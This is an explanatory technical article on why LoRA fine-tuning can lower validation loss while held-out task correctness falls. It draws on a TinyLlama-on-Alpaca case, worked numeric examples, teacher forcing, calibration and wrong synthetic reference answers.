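# Why fine-tuning that lowers validation loss can still reduce held-out task correctness

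## What validation loss and task correctness measure

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Each example pairs a prompt with a reference answer, which the model learns to reproduce. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on a few thousand questions about its own procedures, so that the model answers in the hospital's terms. The base model is the model before fine-tuning, even if its developers had already trained it to follow instructions.

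The easiest way to check whether training is working is to set some examples aside and measure how much probability the model gives to their reference answers. This measure is called validation loss, and it is lower when the model gives those answers more probability. Validation loss usually falls during fine-tuning, and the model often gets better at its task too. But a fine-tuned model can have a lower validation loss than its base model and still answer fewer questions correctly. People usually take a lower loss to mean that the model has improved, and they can easily miss a drop in correctness because training software routinely reports the loss, while measuring correctness takes a separate test.

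### Fine-tuning with LoRA

A language model computes with large matrices of numbers, its weights. Full fine-tuning changes all of them. The most common cheaper method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. It leaves each original matrix W fixed and trains a correction to it. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from an AI company, writes the adapted matrix as

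W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here B and A are two thin matrices, and α is a constant that scales the correction. If W has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is the rank. A lower rank leaves fewer numbers to train and limits the possible changes to W more. If W is 2,048 × 2,048 and the rank is 16, W holds about 4.2 million numbers, while B and A together hold 65,536. The adapter consists of the added matrices across all the layers.

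Training starts with B at zero, which makes the correction zero, so the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the base model. Any later difference in loss or correctness comes from training.

### Loss per token

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and only one of those probabilities enters the loss: that of the token in the reference text. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used fine-tuning tool, calls this token-level cross-entropy. The tool logs it as an average:

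L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The prompt is x, the reference answer is the sequence y₁ to y_T, and T is its length in tokens. The loss is in nats when the logarithm is natural. A token's loss is 0 if the model assigned it probability 1, 0.69 nats if it assigned 0.5, and 2.30 nats if it assigned 0.1. An answer made of the last two tokens has a loss of 1.50 nats, the average of their losses.

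Perplexity is validation loss on another scale. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines it as the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood, so a loss of 1.50 nats is a perplexity of about 4.5, equivalent to a uniform guess among four or five tokens. Both numbers depend on how the tokenizer splits text, which makes many comparisons between unrelated models unreliable. A fine-tuned model and its base model normally share a tokenizer, so they usually avoid this problem.

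To compute validation loss, the model predicts each token from the *reference* tokens before it, so it never has to write its own answer. The same is true of "mean token accuracy", which the Hugging Face tool also logs. This metric is the share of positions where the model's top choice matches the reference token. Despite its name, it does not measure whether answers are right. Developers also differ over which tokens to count. For prompt-and-answer examples, the tool computes the loss only on the answer by default, but one setting includes the prompt too.

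### Task correctness and the two meanings of "held-out"

Task correctness is the share of questions the model answers correctly, judged by a check that does not depend on the model's probabilities. For arithmetic, the check can compare the final number with the true one, and for code, it can run the program against tests. A correct answer gets full credit even if it is worded quite differently from the reference answer.

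Many popular benchmarks don't quite meet this definition. In the multiple-choice format that *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) describes, the model doesn't write an answer. Instead, the software computes the model's probability for each option and treats the most probable one as its choice. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) points out that such a test measures how well a model ranks given options, but not how well it writes. The resulting score is a stand-in for task correctness, and "accuracy" below means a score of this kind unless otherwise noted.

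Even multiple-choice accuracy, a stand-in for task correctness, does not always track validation loss. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) explains that validation loss depends on the absolute probability of one text, while multiple-choice accuracy depends on how the options compare. In the paper's pretraining runs (pretraining is the first, long training on a huge body of text), accuracy kept rising after validation loss had started to get worse. *EdgeFlowerTune* (2026) compares methods for fine-tuning across many small devices. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, one method had the lowest loss and another had the highest accuracy.

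The term "held-out" is ambiguous because people use it for two kinds of data. A validation split is a set of examples set aside from the same source as the training data, which developers use to choose settings or a stopping point. A held-out task is a set of questions that represent the intended use and play no part in training or selection, and they can come from any source. The model trains on neither, but it can do well on unseen examples from its training source, which are in-distribution, and still do badly on the questions people will ask it.

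### A measured case: TinyLlama on Alpaca

Franklin (2026), in *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching*, measured both validation loss and task correctness. The base model was TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat, a small open model already trained for conversation. Franklin fine-tuned it with rank-16 LoRA adapters on 3,000 examples from Alpaca. In the simulated federated set-up, ten clients trained on separate shares of the data and a server merged their adapters. Each adapter has 2.25 million trainable weights, about 0.2% of the model's 1.1 billion.

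Alpaca is synthetic data, meaning a model wrote it. To make it, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (*Alpaca*, 2023) started with 175 instructions and answers written by people and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produce 52,000 more.

Franklin set aside 500 further Alpaca examples to measure the loss. To measure accuracy, Franklin used 500 questions each from BoolQ (yes/no questions about a Wikipedia passage), HellaSwag (picking the most plausible continuation of a text), ARC-Easy (school science) and MMLU (exam questions across many subjects). Franklin then repeated the procedure with a larger model, LLaMA-3.2-3B. The ranges for loss cover five ways of merging the adapters, and those for accuracy cover three.

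| | TinyLlama-1.1B, base | TinyLlama-1.1B, fine-tuned | LLaMA-3.2-3B, base | LLaMA-3.2-3B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out Alpaca loss (nats) | 1.935 | 1.335–1.361 | not computed | not computed |
| BoolQ | 62.6% | 55.2–56.2% | 70.6% | 73.6–73.9% |
| HellaSwag | 44.8% | 42.0% | 54.0% | 53.5–53.9% |
| ARC-Easy | 27.4% | 24.6–25.2% | 83.2% | 83.6–83.9% |
| MMLU | 25.0% (chance) | omitted | 54.4% | 55.7–55.8% |

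TinyLlama's loss fell substantially. Perplexity dropped from 6.93 to between 3.80 and 3.90, so the typical (geometric mean) probability of a token rose from about 14% to about 26%. Repeating the training with other random seeds changed the loss by less than 0.001. Franklin computed the loss over the whole formatted text, including the prompt, so part of the fall may reflect better prediction of instructions and the fixed headings around them. Franklin also left out Alpaca's optional input field, which about 40% of the examples use. An instruction to summarise a passage could therefore appear without the passage, followed by a reference answer that no one could have written from the prompt alone.

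The accuracies need more caution because of sampling error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of an accuracy p over n questions as √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 2.2 percentage points for the base model's BoolQ score. If two models answer separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), here 3.1 points, so a drop must exceed about 6.1 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. BoolQ's drop of 6.4 to 7.4 points is slightly above this threshold, while HellaSwag's drop of 2.8 points and ARC-Easy's of 2.2 to 2.8 are well below it.

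Both models probably answered the same questions, since Franklin sampled with a fixed seed, so comparing them question by question is more precise. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found across a very large number of model pairs that the standard error of a paired difference is typically about the same as that of a single score. By that rule of thumb, the BoolQ drop is about three standard errors, and the other two drops are still under one and a half.

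These calculations don't account for variation between training runs. The TinyLlama accuracies come from one training seed, which all three merging methods share, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The LLaMA runs give a rough idea of how much results vary between seeds, with BoolQ standard deviations of 0.4 to 1.0 points across three seeds. If TinyLlama varies by a similar amount, seed variation alone is unlikely to explain a six-point difference.

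A drop in BoolQ score is also hard to interpret. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) report in *BoolQ* that 62.31% of the answers in its training set are "yes", so a program that always answered "yes" would score about 62%. The TinyLlama base model scored 62.6%. Franklin's explanation is that the base model tended to answer "yes" and that fine-tuning weakened this tendency. If so, the model lost a bias that had helped its score, and may have lost no reading ability. The only evidence for this explanation is that the two percentages are close, and counting "yes" answers before and after fine-tuning would test it. TinyLlama's BoolQ score also fell without any fine-tuning, from 63.21% to 57.83% over the last trillion tokens of pretraining, according to *Training Dynamics of a 1.7B LLaMa Model* (2024).

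ARC-Easy is almost uninformative here. Its questions mostly have four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The base model scored 27.4%, which left very little room for a Drop. *TinyLlama* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports 55.25% for the pretrained model from which the chat version derives. The two versions differ, but a gap that wide suggests that the prompts or the scoring differed too.

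The safe conclusion is narrower than the table suggests, but it is still a problem for anyone who relies on validation loss. Loss fell by 0.6 nats, hundreds of times the variation between seeds, yet correctness did not improve on any of the three benchmarks and probably dropped on one.

LLaMA-3.2-3B showed no comparable drop. Its BoolQ gain of about three points is within the noise, so the result is better described as no harm than as an improvement. Franklin suggests that the smaller model may lack the capacity to absorb the new training without drifting on other tasks, but adds that two model sizes and one dataset cannot rule out other explanations. Another possibility is that TinyLlama-Chat had already been through instruction training, while the larger model, judging by its name, had not. Franklin did not compute held-out loss for the larger model, so that run cannot show loss and accuracy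 improving together.

### The inference in five premises

There are decent reasons to trust validation loss. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) plots mean accuracy on five benchmarks, including HellaSwag, against validation loss, and the models fall on one curve regardless of size or training strategy. For harder benchmarks, where small models score near chance, it plots the probability of the correct response instead of accuracy, which means that part of the result compares one kind of loss with another. Loss is also less noisy than accuracy measured on sampled answers. Thinking Machines chose it for supervised fine-tuning experiments partly because it gave clean results.

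But the curve comes from pretraining, where models start untrained. Fine-tuning starts with a model that can already do many things and trains it to match one narrow source of text. To conclude from a drop in validation loss that the model got better at the task, a developer needs five premises.

1. Lower average token loss means more right answers. The loss spreads over every token of the reference text, while an answer is right or wrong as a whole, so the gains in probability have to land where they change the answer.

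2. The reference answers are right. A model that gives more probability to a wrong reference answer gets a lower loss for it. Alpaca's answers came from another model, and in Franklin's version many of them respond to text that the prompt lacks.

3. Validation examples resemble the intended use. Franklin's split came from Alpaca. Someone who wants Alpaca-style replies could fairly ignore BoolQ, and someone who wants a model to answer questions about passages could not.

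4. Loss ranks runs and checkpoints correctly, a checkpoint being a saved copy of the model at one point in training. Developers depend on this when they pick a learning rate by validation loss, or practise early stopping by keeping the checkpoint with the best validation score. It can fail: in *Double Preconditioning (DoPr)* (2026), LoRA fine-tuning of an 8-billion-weight Llama model at larger learning rates improved validation loss while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, got worse. TinyLlama offers no test either way, since the BoolQ scores of its three fine-tuned versions lie within five questions of one another.

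5. Beating the base model on loss means beating it on the task. The TinyLlama adapters count against this, as do other adapters that lose to their base models. The comparison is lopsided from the start, because the base model has had no training on the dataset's format and phrasing, and a fine-tuned model can gain a good deal of loss from those alone.

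## How average loss can fall while more answers are wrong

Fine-tuning can lower the loss on validation questions while the model answers fewer of them correctly, even if every reference answer is right and the questions are of the same kind that people will ask. This can happen because loss averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to the reference answers, whereas correctness depends only on which answer is most probable.

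### Four yes/no questions

In this example, a model answers four yes/no questions with one token each. It gives whichever word has the higher probability, so it is right whenever the right word's probability is above 0.5.

| | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer, questions 1 to 3 | 0.51 each | 0.99 each |
| Probability of the right answer, question 4 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
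| Loss, questions 1 to 3 (nats) | 0.673 each | 0.010 each |
| Loss, question 4 (nats) | 0.673 | 0.799 |
| Average loss (nats) | 0.673 | 0.207 |
| Right answers | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The loss fell by more than two-thirds, entirely because of three questions that the base model already had right, where extra probability could not change the answer. On question 4, the probability of the correct answer fell by only 0.06, which raised that question's loss by 0.125 nats, but this took the probability below 0.5 and made the model's answer wrong.

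The mismatch can be much larger than one question in four. On 100 such questions, a base model that again gives 0.51 to every right answer has a loss of 0.673 and gets all 100 right. A model that gives 0.99 to six right answers and 0.49 to the other 94 has a slightly lower loss, 0.671, but gets only six right. A result this extreme is mathematically possible, though fine-tuning is very unlikely to produce it.

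How closely the two measures move together varies a lot between tests. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) compared models before and after compression, which shrinks a model so that it takes less compute to run. The correlation between perplexity and accuracy was 0.77 on HellaSwag but only 0.20 on BoolQ, the benchmark on which TinyLlama's score probably dropped. Compression can make every answer option less probable by a similar factor, which worsens perplexity without changing the ranking, or it can affect some options more than others and change the ranking. These correlations may not carry over to fine-tuning, which changes a model differently, but fine-tuning can also affect the options evenly or unevenly.

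### One deciding token in a hundred

Most reference answers are longer than one word, which makes it easier for average loss to fall while the answer becomes wrong. Suppose a worked solution has 100 tokens, and one of them, a number, decides whether the answer is right. The base model gives the right number a probability of 0.6, a loss of 0.511 nats, and the other 99 tokens average 1.0 nats. After fine-tuning, the 99 tokens average 0.4 nats, but the right number's probability has dropped to 0.3, a loss of 1.204 nats, and a wrong number's has risen to 0.5. Average loss over the solution has fallen from 0.995 to 0.408 nats per token, although the wrong number is now more likely than the right one.

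Average loss before: (99 × 1.0 + 0.511) / 100 = 0.995

Average loss after: (99 × 0.4 + 1.204) / 100 = 0.408

The average loss has more than halved. But under greedy decoding, where the model always writes its most probable token, it now writes the wrong number instead of the right one. If the software instead samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, the model is half as likely as before to write the right number.

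Halving the probability of the answer token in a 100-token solution adds only 0.007 nats to the average loss. The other 99 tokens can cancel this increase if the loss on each falls by 0.007 nats, which takes a rise of less than 1% in their probabilities. Fine-tuning data offers many gains at least this large. For example, a model can learn that every solution in the set opens with the same phrase, numbers its steps or ends with "The answer is", none of which helps it find the correct number.

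### Which tokens carry the loss

Whether real fine-tuning resembles this example depends on how loss is distributed across tokens. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, measured this distribution for long mathematical solutions. They had two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b, solve the same set of about 500,000 problems, and kept only solutions that reached the correct final answer. They then fine-tuned four smaller models on each set of solutions. Training loss settled at about 0.2 to 0.3 on the DeepSeek solutions and about 0.6 on the gpt-oss solutions, yet the models trained on the DeepSeek solutions solved fewer new problems. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, Llama3.1-8B scored 29.5% after training on DeepSeek solutions and 50.5% after training on gpt-oss solutions. For the other three models,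 the gap was about five points. Neither longer training nor a higher limit on output length closed the gap.

Most tokens contributed very little to the average loss. In Qwen3-8B, about 55% of tokens had a loss below 0.1 before training, and about 75% did after training on the DeepSeek solutions. The high losses were largely on words that set the direction of the argument, such as "Perhaps" and "Another" in DeepSeek's text and "Thus" and "yields" in gpt-oss's. After training, a sample of these words still had an average loss of 1.53 in the DeepSeek solutions and 1.78 in the gpt-oss solutions, so they were almost equally hard to predict in both sets. DeepSeek's overall loss was lower mainly because its solutions contain a larger share of routine text, such as simple sums. Li and colleagues call this a dilution effect.

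This is good evidence that an average can depend heavily on the amount of easy text. It is weaker evidence about premise 1, because Li and colleagues compared training losses on two different texts and did not show validation loss and correctness falling together in one run. A separate explanation for the accuracy gap is that DeepSeek's solutions switched to a new approach more often (33% of steps, against 22.5% for gpt-oss), and the smaller models learned to do the same. When Li and colleagues removed the 10% of DeepSeek solutions that switched approach the most, Qwen2.5-7B's average score rose by up to 3.6 points.

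Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, write the division into the loss itself:

L = L(capability) + L(style)

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 80,000 programming solutions by GPT-OSS-120B, a much stronger programming model. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 55.1% to 41.3% on LiveCodeBench-V5, which runs programs against tests, and from 18.8% to 8.7% on OJBench, a similar benchmark. They then built a second set of solutions to the same questions, using two kinds of tokens. GPT-OSS-120B wrote the capability tokens, which bear directly on the task, like code and numbers, and Qwen3-8B wrote the style tokens, which set the tone or connect ideas, like "wait" and "but". Training on these mixed solutions raised the scores to 62.9% and 25.4%.

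Those results measure correctness, and a difference of more than 20 points on LiveCodeBench-V5 is hard to dismiss. But besides differing in style, the second training set probably contained better programs, because the mixed method scored 11 points higher than GPT-OSS on OJBench under the same length limit. Huang and colleagues also did not filter out failed solutions, so wrong reference answers are a separate problem.

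Sorting tokens by type is also difficult because the same word can be classified differently. Huang and colleagues count "wait" as style, though they cite evidence that such words help a model reason, while Li and colleagues list "Wait" among the key reasoning tokens. A better way to find the tokens that decide an answer is to change them and test the result. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) replaces one token in a correct solution and checks whether the final answer is still right. In its example, replacing "calculate" with "determine" makes no difference, but replacing "consider" with "break" leads to a wrong answer. The paper argues that only a small fraction of tokens are decisive, though ordinary fine-tuning gives all tokens equal weight.

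Even on short texts where the important word is obvious, loss may not depend mainly on that word. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) compares pairs of sentences that differ in one or a few pivotal tokens, and measures how much of the perplexity difference comes from those tokens. On a task about stereotypes, the pivotal tokens accounted for up to half of the difference. Across the main tasks, their share did not correlate with accuracy, and models could score well on some tasks even when most of the difference came from other tokens.

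If the tokens that decide whether an answer is correct get too little weight in the loss, extra training on them should help. *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Shi, Kou and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training five models on whole worked solutions and then, in a second stage, on the final answers alone. All five had higher average scores than models given only the first stage. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the score rose from 0.802 to 0.844. But the score is 70% accuracy and 30% adherence to a format, and the second stage also added more training. The result fits the idea that long reasoning outweighs the answer in the loss, but it doesn't isolate that as the cause.

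### Teacher forcing

The second worked example assumed that the text before the deciding token was correct. This is always the case when validation loss is computed, because the model predicts each token from the preceding reference text rather than from its own output. This is called teacher forcing, and most language models are also trained this way.

Suppose the reference solution to a problem is "12 boxes of 15 pens make 180 pens. Taking away 30 leaves 150." A model gives its highest probability to 170 where the text has 180. The software records a high loss for that token but keeps the reference 180 in the context, so the model easily predicts 150. In this evaluation, the model makes one poor prediction and gets the final answer right. When a user asks the question, the model writes 170 and continues from that number, so it subtracts 30 correctly and answers 140.

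Errors that barely raise the average loss can make many more answers wrong. For example, a 400-token solution might contain 20 calculations, all of which must be right for the final answer to be right. If errors are independent and the chance of getting each calculation right drops from 0.99 to 0.97, the chance of a right final answer drops from 82% to 54%. The average loss rises by only about 0.001 nats per token, which a slight improvement in predicting the phrasing would more than offset.

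Models are trained to continue reference text but must continue their own text when they generate, a mismatch called exposure bias. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) measured it in a small student model trained to imitate a larger teacher on images and text. The test used 1,000 held-out examples, all with responses longer than 100 tokens. At each position, the researchers measured how far the student's probabilities diverged from the teacher's, first with the reference text as context and then with the student's own text. The gap between the two total divergences grew with response length. The examples came from the same source as the training data, so a change of topic cannot explain the gap.

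*Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) found a similar build-up when a student model learned to reason from a teacher model's solutions. It also found that the teacher's predictions on the student's text diverged increasingly from its predictions on its own text. Some of the growing divergence may therefore arise only because the two texts differ, which does not necessarily make the student's text wrong.

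Stronger evidence that errors cause more errors comes from tasks with a checkable answer at every step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave models long runs of easy steps, in which they looked up a number and added it to a running total. Models made more errors when their context contained their own earlier errors. Gemma3 12B performed considerably better when it saw only the most recent steps, but asking models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem. According to a summary of the findings in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect appeared regardless of model size and vanished when models used a "thinking" mode, reasoning at length before answering. Teacher forcing may therefore hide less of this effect in a reasoning model than in one that answers straight away.

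Fine-tuning on correct solutions could even make it harder for a model to recover from a mistake. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026), a position paper, argues that if every earlier step in the training text is right, the model isn't trained to notice and fix a wrong one. That seems plausible for the pen problem, where the reference text contains nothing like "170, no, 180". The argument would apply less to solutions that include false starts, as many of DeepSeek's do.

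The 20-calculation example is probably too pessimistic as a general model. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the idea that errors compound token by token. The most common answer among several samples is often more accurate than a single answer, whereas compounding errors should make the samples fail in different ways. Error rates also fall at some points in a text. Many errors are harmless, and models correct others. Teacher forcing therefore still leaves a gap between validation loss and correctness, but its size can't be determined from the loss alone.

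### Overconfidence, and loss that rises while accuracy holds

Loss can also rise while the number of correct answers stays the same. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 to the right answers to four yes/no questions, and further training changes these to 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01. The model still gets three questions right, but its average loss rises from 0.308 to 1.159 nats. Almost all of the new loss comes from the fourth question, which the model already got wrong and now gets wrong with 99% confidence.

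Researchers first studied this closely in image classifiers. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. Late in training, its loss on test images rose while its error rate on them fell from 29% to 27%. Guo and colleagues explained that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. It then becomes too confident on new images, including the ones it gets wrong.

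Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, measured loss separately for correctly classified and misclassified images. They trained another network on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and its average test loss began to rise after 150 epochs, or passes through the training data. Loss kept falling on the images the network classified correctly, so the whole rise came from those it misclassified.

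The same thing happens in language models. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* reports pretraining a conventional model with 1 billion weights for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion distinct tokens, far more repetition than is usual. Validation loss eventually began to rise. On multiple-choice questions, both right and wrong options became less probable, but the wrong ones lost probability faster, and the gap between the average loss on right and wrong options kept widening after validation loss began to rise. This happened whether the training text came from the same source as the validation text or a different one. The researchers suggest that repetition made the model overconfident about particular stretches of text while it was still getting better at telling right options from wrong ones.

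An average gap could widen while the ranking flips on some questions, so a wider gap alone does not prove that accuracy improved. Here, accuracy also rose. There is less evidence about answers that models write themselves. On programming benchmarks, performance usually got worse some time after validation loss did. The researchers offer only a hypothesis for the delay, which is that overconfidence on unimportant tokens does little harm.

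Loss rises in all these cases, but the process can also run in reverse. If a model gets a question wrong and its probability for the correct answer goes from 0.01 back to 0.4, its loss on that question falls sharply even though its answer is still wrong. So part of a fall in validation loss may come from the model becoming less overconfident, without any gain in correctness.

### Calibration error and refinement error

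There is a precise way to separate confidence from the ability to tell answers apart. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that it gets 80% of questions right among those where its confidence is 80%. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, use a standard result that splits expected cross-entropy into two parts:

expected loss = E[KL(C ‖ f)] + E[H(C)]

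Here f is the set of probabilities the model gives, and C is how often each answer is right among questions where the model gives those probabilities. The first term, calibration error, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which is zero when f and C match and grows as they differ more. The second term, refinement error, uses entropy (H), which measures the uncertainty that would remain after perfectly correcting the model's confidence.

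Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analysed a simple case that shows how the parts can trade off. A model answers yes/no questions with the same confidence every time. If its accuracy is a and its confidence is c, then

loss = −a log c − (1 − a) log(1 − c)

They found that an accurate but underconfident model can lower its loss by becoming more confident, even if its accuracy drops substantially. The table applies their formula to two invented models and splits each loss as described above. It assumes that each model is as accurate on its yes answers as on its no answers.

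| | Hesitant model | Confident model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 77% |
| Confidence | 60% | 80% |
| Calibration error (nats) | 0.226 | 0.003 |
| Refinement error (nats) | 0.325 | 0.539 |
| Total loss (nats) | 0.551 | 0.542 |

The confident model has the lower loss but answers 13 fewer questions correctly per hundred. It has become much worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, which raises the loss, but its better calibration lowers the loss by slightly more. A base model could easily resemble the hesitant model, since it may spread its probability over "Yes", "yes" and "The answer is yes" until fine-tuning teaches it the form the dataset uses.

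Calibration error is easy to remove with temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended. This method multiplies all of a model's log-probabilities by one constant, then rescales the resulting probabilities so that they add up to 1. It changes the model's confidence but not the order of its answers, so accuracy stays the same. In the first worked example, a constant of 100 would raise the base model's probabilities from 0.51 to 0.98 and cut its loss to 0.018 nats. No constant brings the fine-tuned model's loss noticeably below 0.207 nats, because extra confidence increases the loss on its one wrong answer. After scaling, the base model, which has more right answers, also has the lower loss.

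The two errors often reach their lowest points at different times. When Berta and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, refinement error reached its minimum later than total loss did. This helps explain Guo and colleagues' curve, where a network kept improving at classification as its loss rose. It also means that choosing the checkpoint with the lowest total loss can miss the one with the lowest refinement error.

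Even among well-calibrated models, lower loss does not reliably mean more correct answers. Suppose one model is 80% sure of every yes/no answer and is right 80% of the time. Another is certain and right on 40% of the questions and guesses on the remaining 60%, so it gets 70% right overall. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the less accurate model has the lower loss, 0.416 nats against 0.500. Loss depends on how uncertainty is spread over questions, so certainty on a few can offset guessing on many. Temperature scaling also does not fix dilution, because it applies one constant to every token, and in a 100-token answer the 99 unimportant tokens will largely determine which constant works best.

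### How low a loss guarantees right answers

A low enough loss guarantees a right answer. For a one-token answer, the threshold is log 2, or 0.693 nats. Below that, the right token has a probability above 0.5, so no other token can be as likely. For a longer answer, the same threshold applies to the *total* loss over all its tokens. If the total is below 0.693, every token must have a probability above 0.5, so greedy decoding reproduces the reference answer word for word. Teacher forcing then makes no difference, because the model's own text is the reference text.

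This gives a bound for a whole validation set. Each answer that greedy decoding fails to reproduce has a total loss of at least 0.693 nats. So if the answers average T tokens and the loss averages L nats per token,

share of answers not reproduced ≤ T × L / 0.693

In the first worked example, T is 1. The base model's loss of 0.673 allows up to 97% wrong answers, though it had none. The fine-tuned model's loss of 0.207 allows at most 30%, or one of the four questions, and it did get one wrong. Fine-tuning raised the guaranteed minimum accuracy from 3% to 70%, while actual accuracy fell from 100% to 75%. A fall in loss always lowers the maximum possible error rate, but the actual error rate could still rise because the base model's was far below its maximum.

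The guarantee soon becomes useless as answers get longer. For 100-token answers, guaranteeing that 90% are right requires an average loss of 0.0007 nats, but the second worked example ended at 0.408. Sampling has a similarly strict requirement. Veličković and colleagues note that if each right token has a probability of at least 1 − γ, the chance of any error in N tokens is at most Nγ, so a 10% error rate over 100 tokens requires γ to be 0.001. The DeepSeek solutions that Li and colleagues used had more than 200 steps on average. Even if each step were a single token, the bound would guarantee nothing until loss fell below 0.0035, but training loss stayed at 0.2 or above.

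More training would not usually meet this condition, because good solutions can be worded differently. If half of all good solutions have "so" at some point and half have "therefore", a perfect model gives each word a probability of 0.5 and has a loss of 0.693 nats on that token alone, which is the entire allowance. A model can still answer well without meeting the condition, because it doesn't have to reproduce the wording of a particular solution. After training on those same DeepSeek solutions, Qwen2.5-7B solved 95% of the problems in MATH500, one of Li and colleagues' benchmarks.

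Veličković and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of transformers (the design behind most language models), no fixed level of average loss guarantees correct answers at every length. Their proof concerns copying strings of 0s and 1s. Suppose a model confidently copies strings of zeros of any length. Changing the last digit of a very long string to 1 hardly changes the model's predictions, so it still writes 0 there and the copy is wrong. The loss on that digit is bounded, so its effect on the average shrinks toward zero as the string gets longer. The researchers saw the same pattern in a small transformer and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B. The theorem shows only that such strings exist, not that they are common in ordinary use.

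Loss tracks correctness much more closely when answers are short and can be written only one way. Veličković and colleagues trained another small transformer to tell whether a string of up to 16 digits contains an odd number of 1s, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. On unseen strings from the same range of lengths, the correlation between loss and F1 score, a measure of correctness, was −0.94.

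## When the reference answers are wrong

Premise 2 is that the reference answers are right. A developer cannot check this with validation loss, because it only compares the model's probabilities with those answers. The problem is worst with synthetic data, where another language model, the generator, writes both the training and validation answers and probably makes the same kinds of mistake in both.

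### Why the lowest loss is a copy of the source

Let q(y | x) be the probability that the source of the answers responds to question x with answer y. The source could be a person, a textbook or a generator. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the fine-tuned model gives to the same answer. The expected loss on a question is

expected loss = −Σ q(y | x) log p(y | x)

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Subtracting Σ q log q and adding it back splits this into two parts:

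expected loss = −Σ q log q + Σ q log(q/p) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

H(q), the entropy of the source's answers, doesn't depend on the model, so training can't change it. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when p and q are identical, so the lowest possible loss is H(q), and only an exact copy of the source reaches it. *Information Theory for Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture slides from SLDS-LMU, derives the standard equivalence between minimising cross-entropy and minimising the divergence from the data source. The result also holds for long answers. The loss per token is the total loss divided by the average answer length, which depends only on the source, so an exact copy of the source still minimises it.

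The formula doesn't measure whether the source's answers are correct, so a model that copies the source exactly also copies its errors. A validation split from the same source has the same answer distribution q, so the exact copy also has the lowest validation loss. Testing on held-out examples reveals when a model has only memorised its training answers, because those answers don't help on new questions, but it can't reveal errors that the training and validation answers share.

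### A generator that is right 70% of the time

Suppose the base model answers 80% of a set of yes/no questions correctly and the generator only 70%. The base model always gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.8, and its mistakes are independent of the generator's. The two agree on 62% of questions (both right on 56%, both wrong on 6%), so the base model's loss on the generator's answers is 0.750 nats.

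The effect of fine-tuning depends on how the generator's errors are distributed. A consistent generator gets the same 30% of questions wrong every time, while a scattered generator has a 30% chance of error each time it answers any question. The table compares the base model with a copy of each generator. The copy of the consistent generator is near-perfect and assigns probability 0.99 to whatever the generator would answer. The copy of the scattered generator is perfect and assigns probability 0.7 to every right answer. All three models use greedy decoding.

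| | Base model | Copy of consistent generator | Copy of scattered generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the generator's answers (nats) | 0.750 | 0.010 | 0.611 |
| Loss on the true answers (nats) | 0.500 | 1.389 | 0.357 |
| Right answers | 80% | 70% | 100% |

Copying the consistent generator nearly eliminates the validation loss, but the model gets ten fewer answers right in every hundred. More than half of the fall in loss comes from the 30% of questions with a wrong reference answer, because the base model disagreed with the generator most on those questions. Loss on the true answers would have shown this drop in correctness, but a developer who has only the generator's answers can't compute it.

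A model that copies the scattered generator gets a perfect score, because the right answer is the most probable one on every question. Yet its loss falls by only 0.139 nats, less than a fifth as much as the loss fell when correctness dropped. A large fall in loss on synthetic answers therefore doesn't show that the answers were good.

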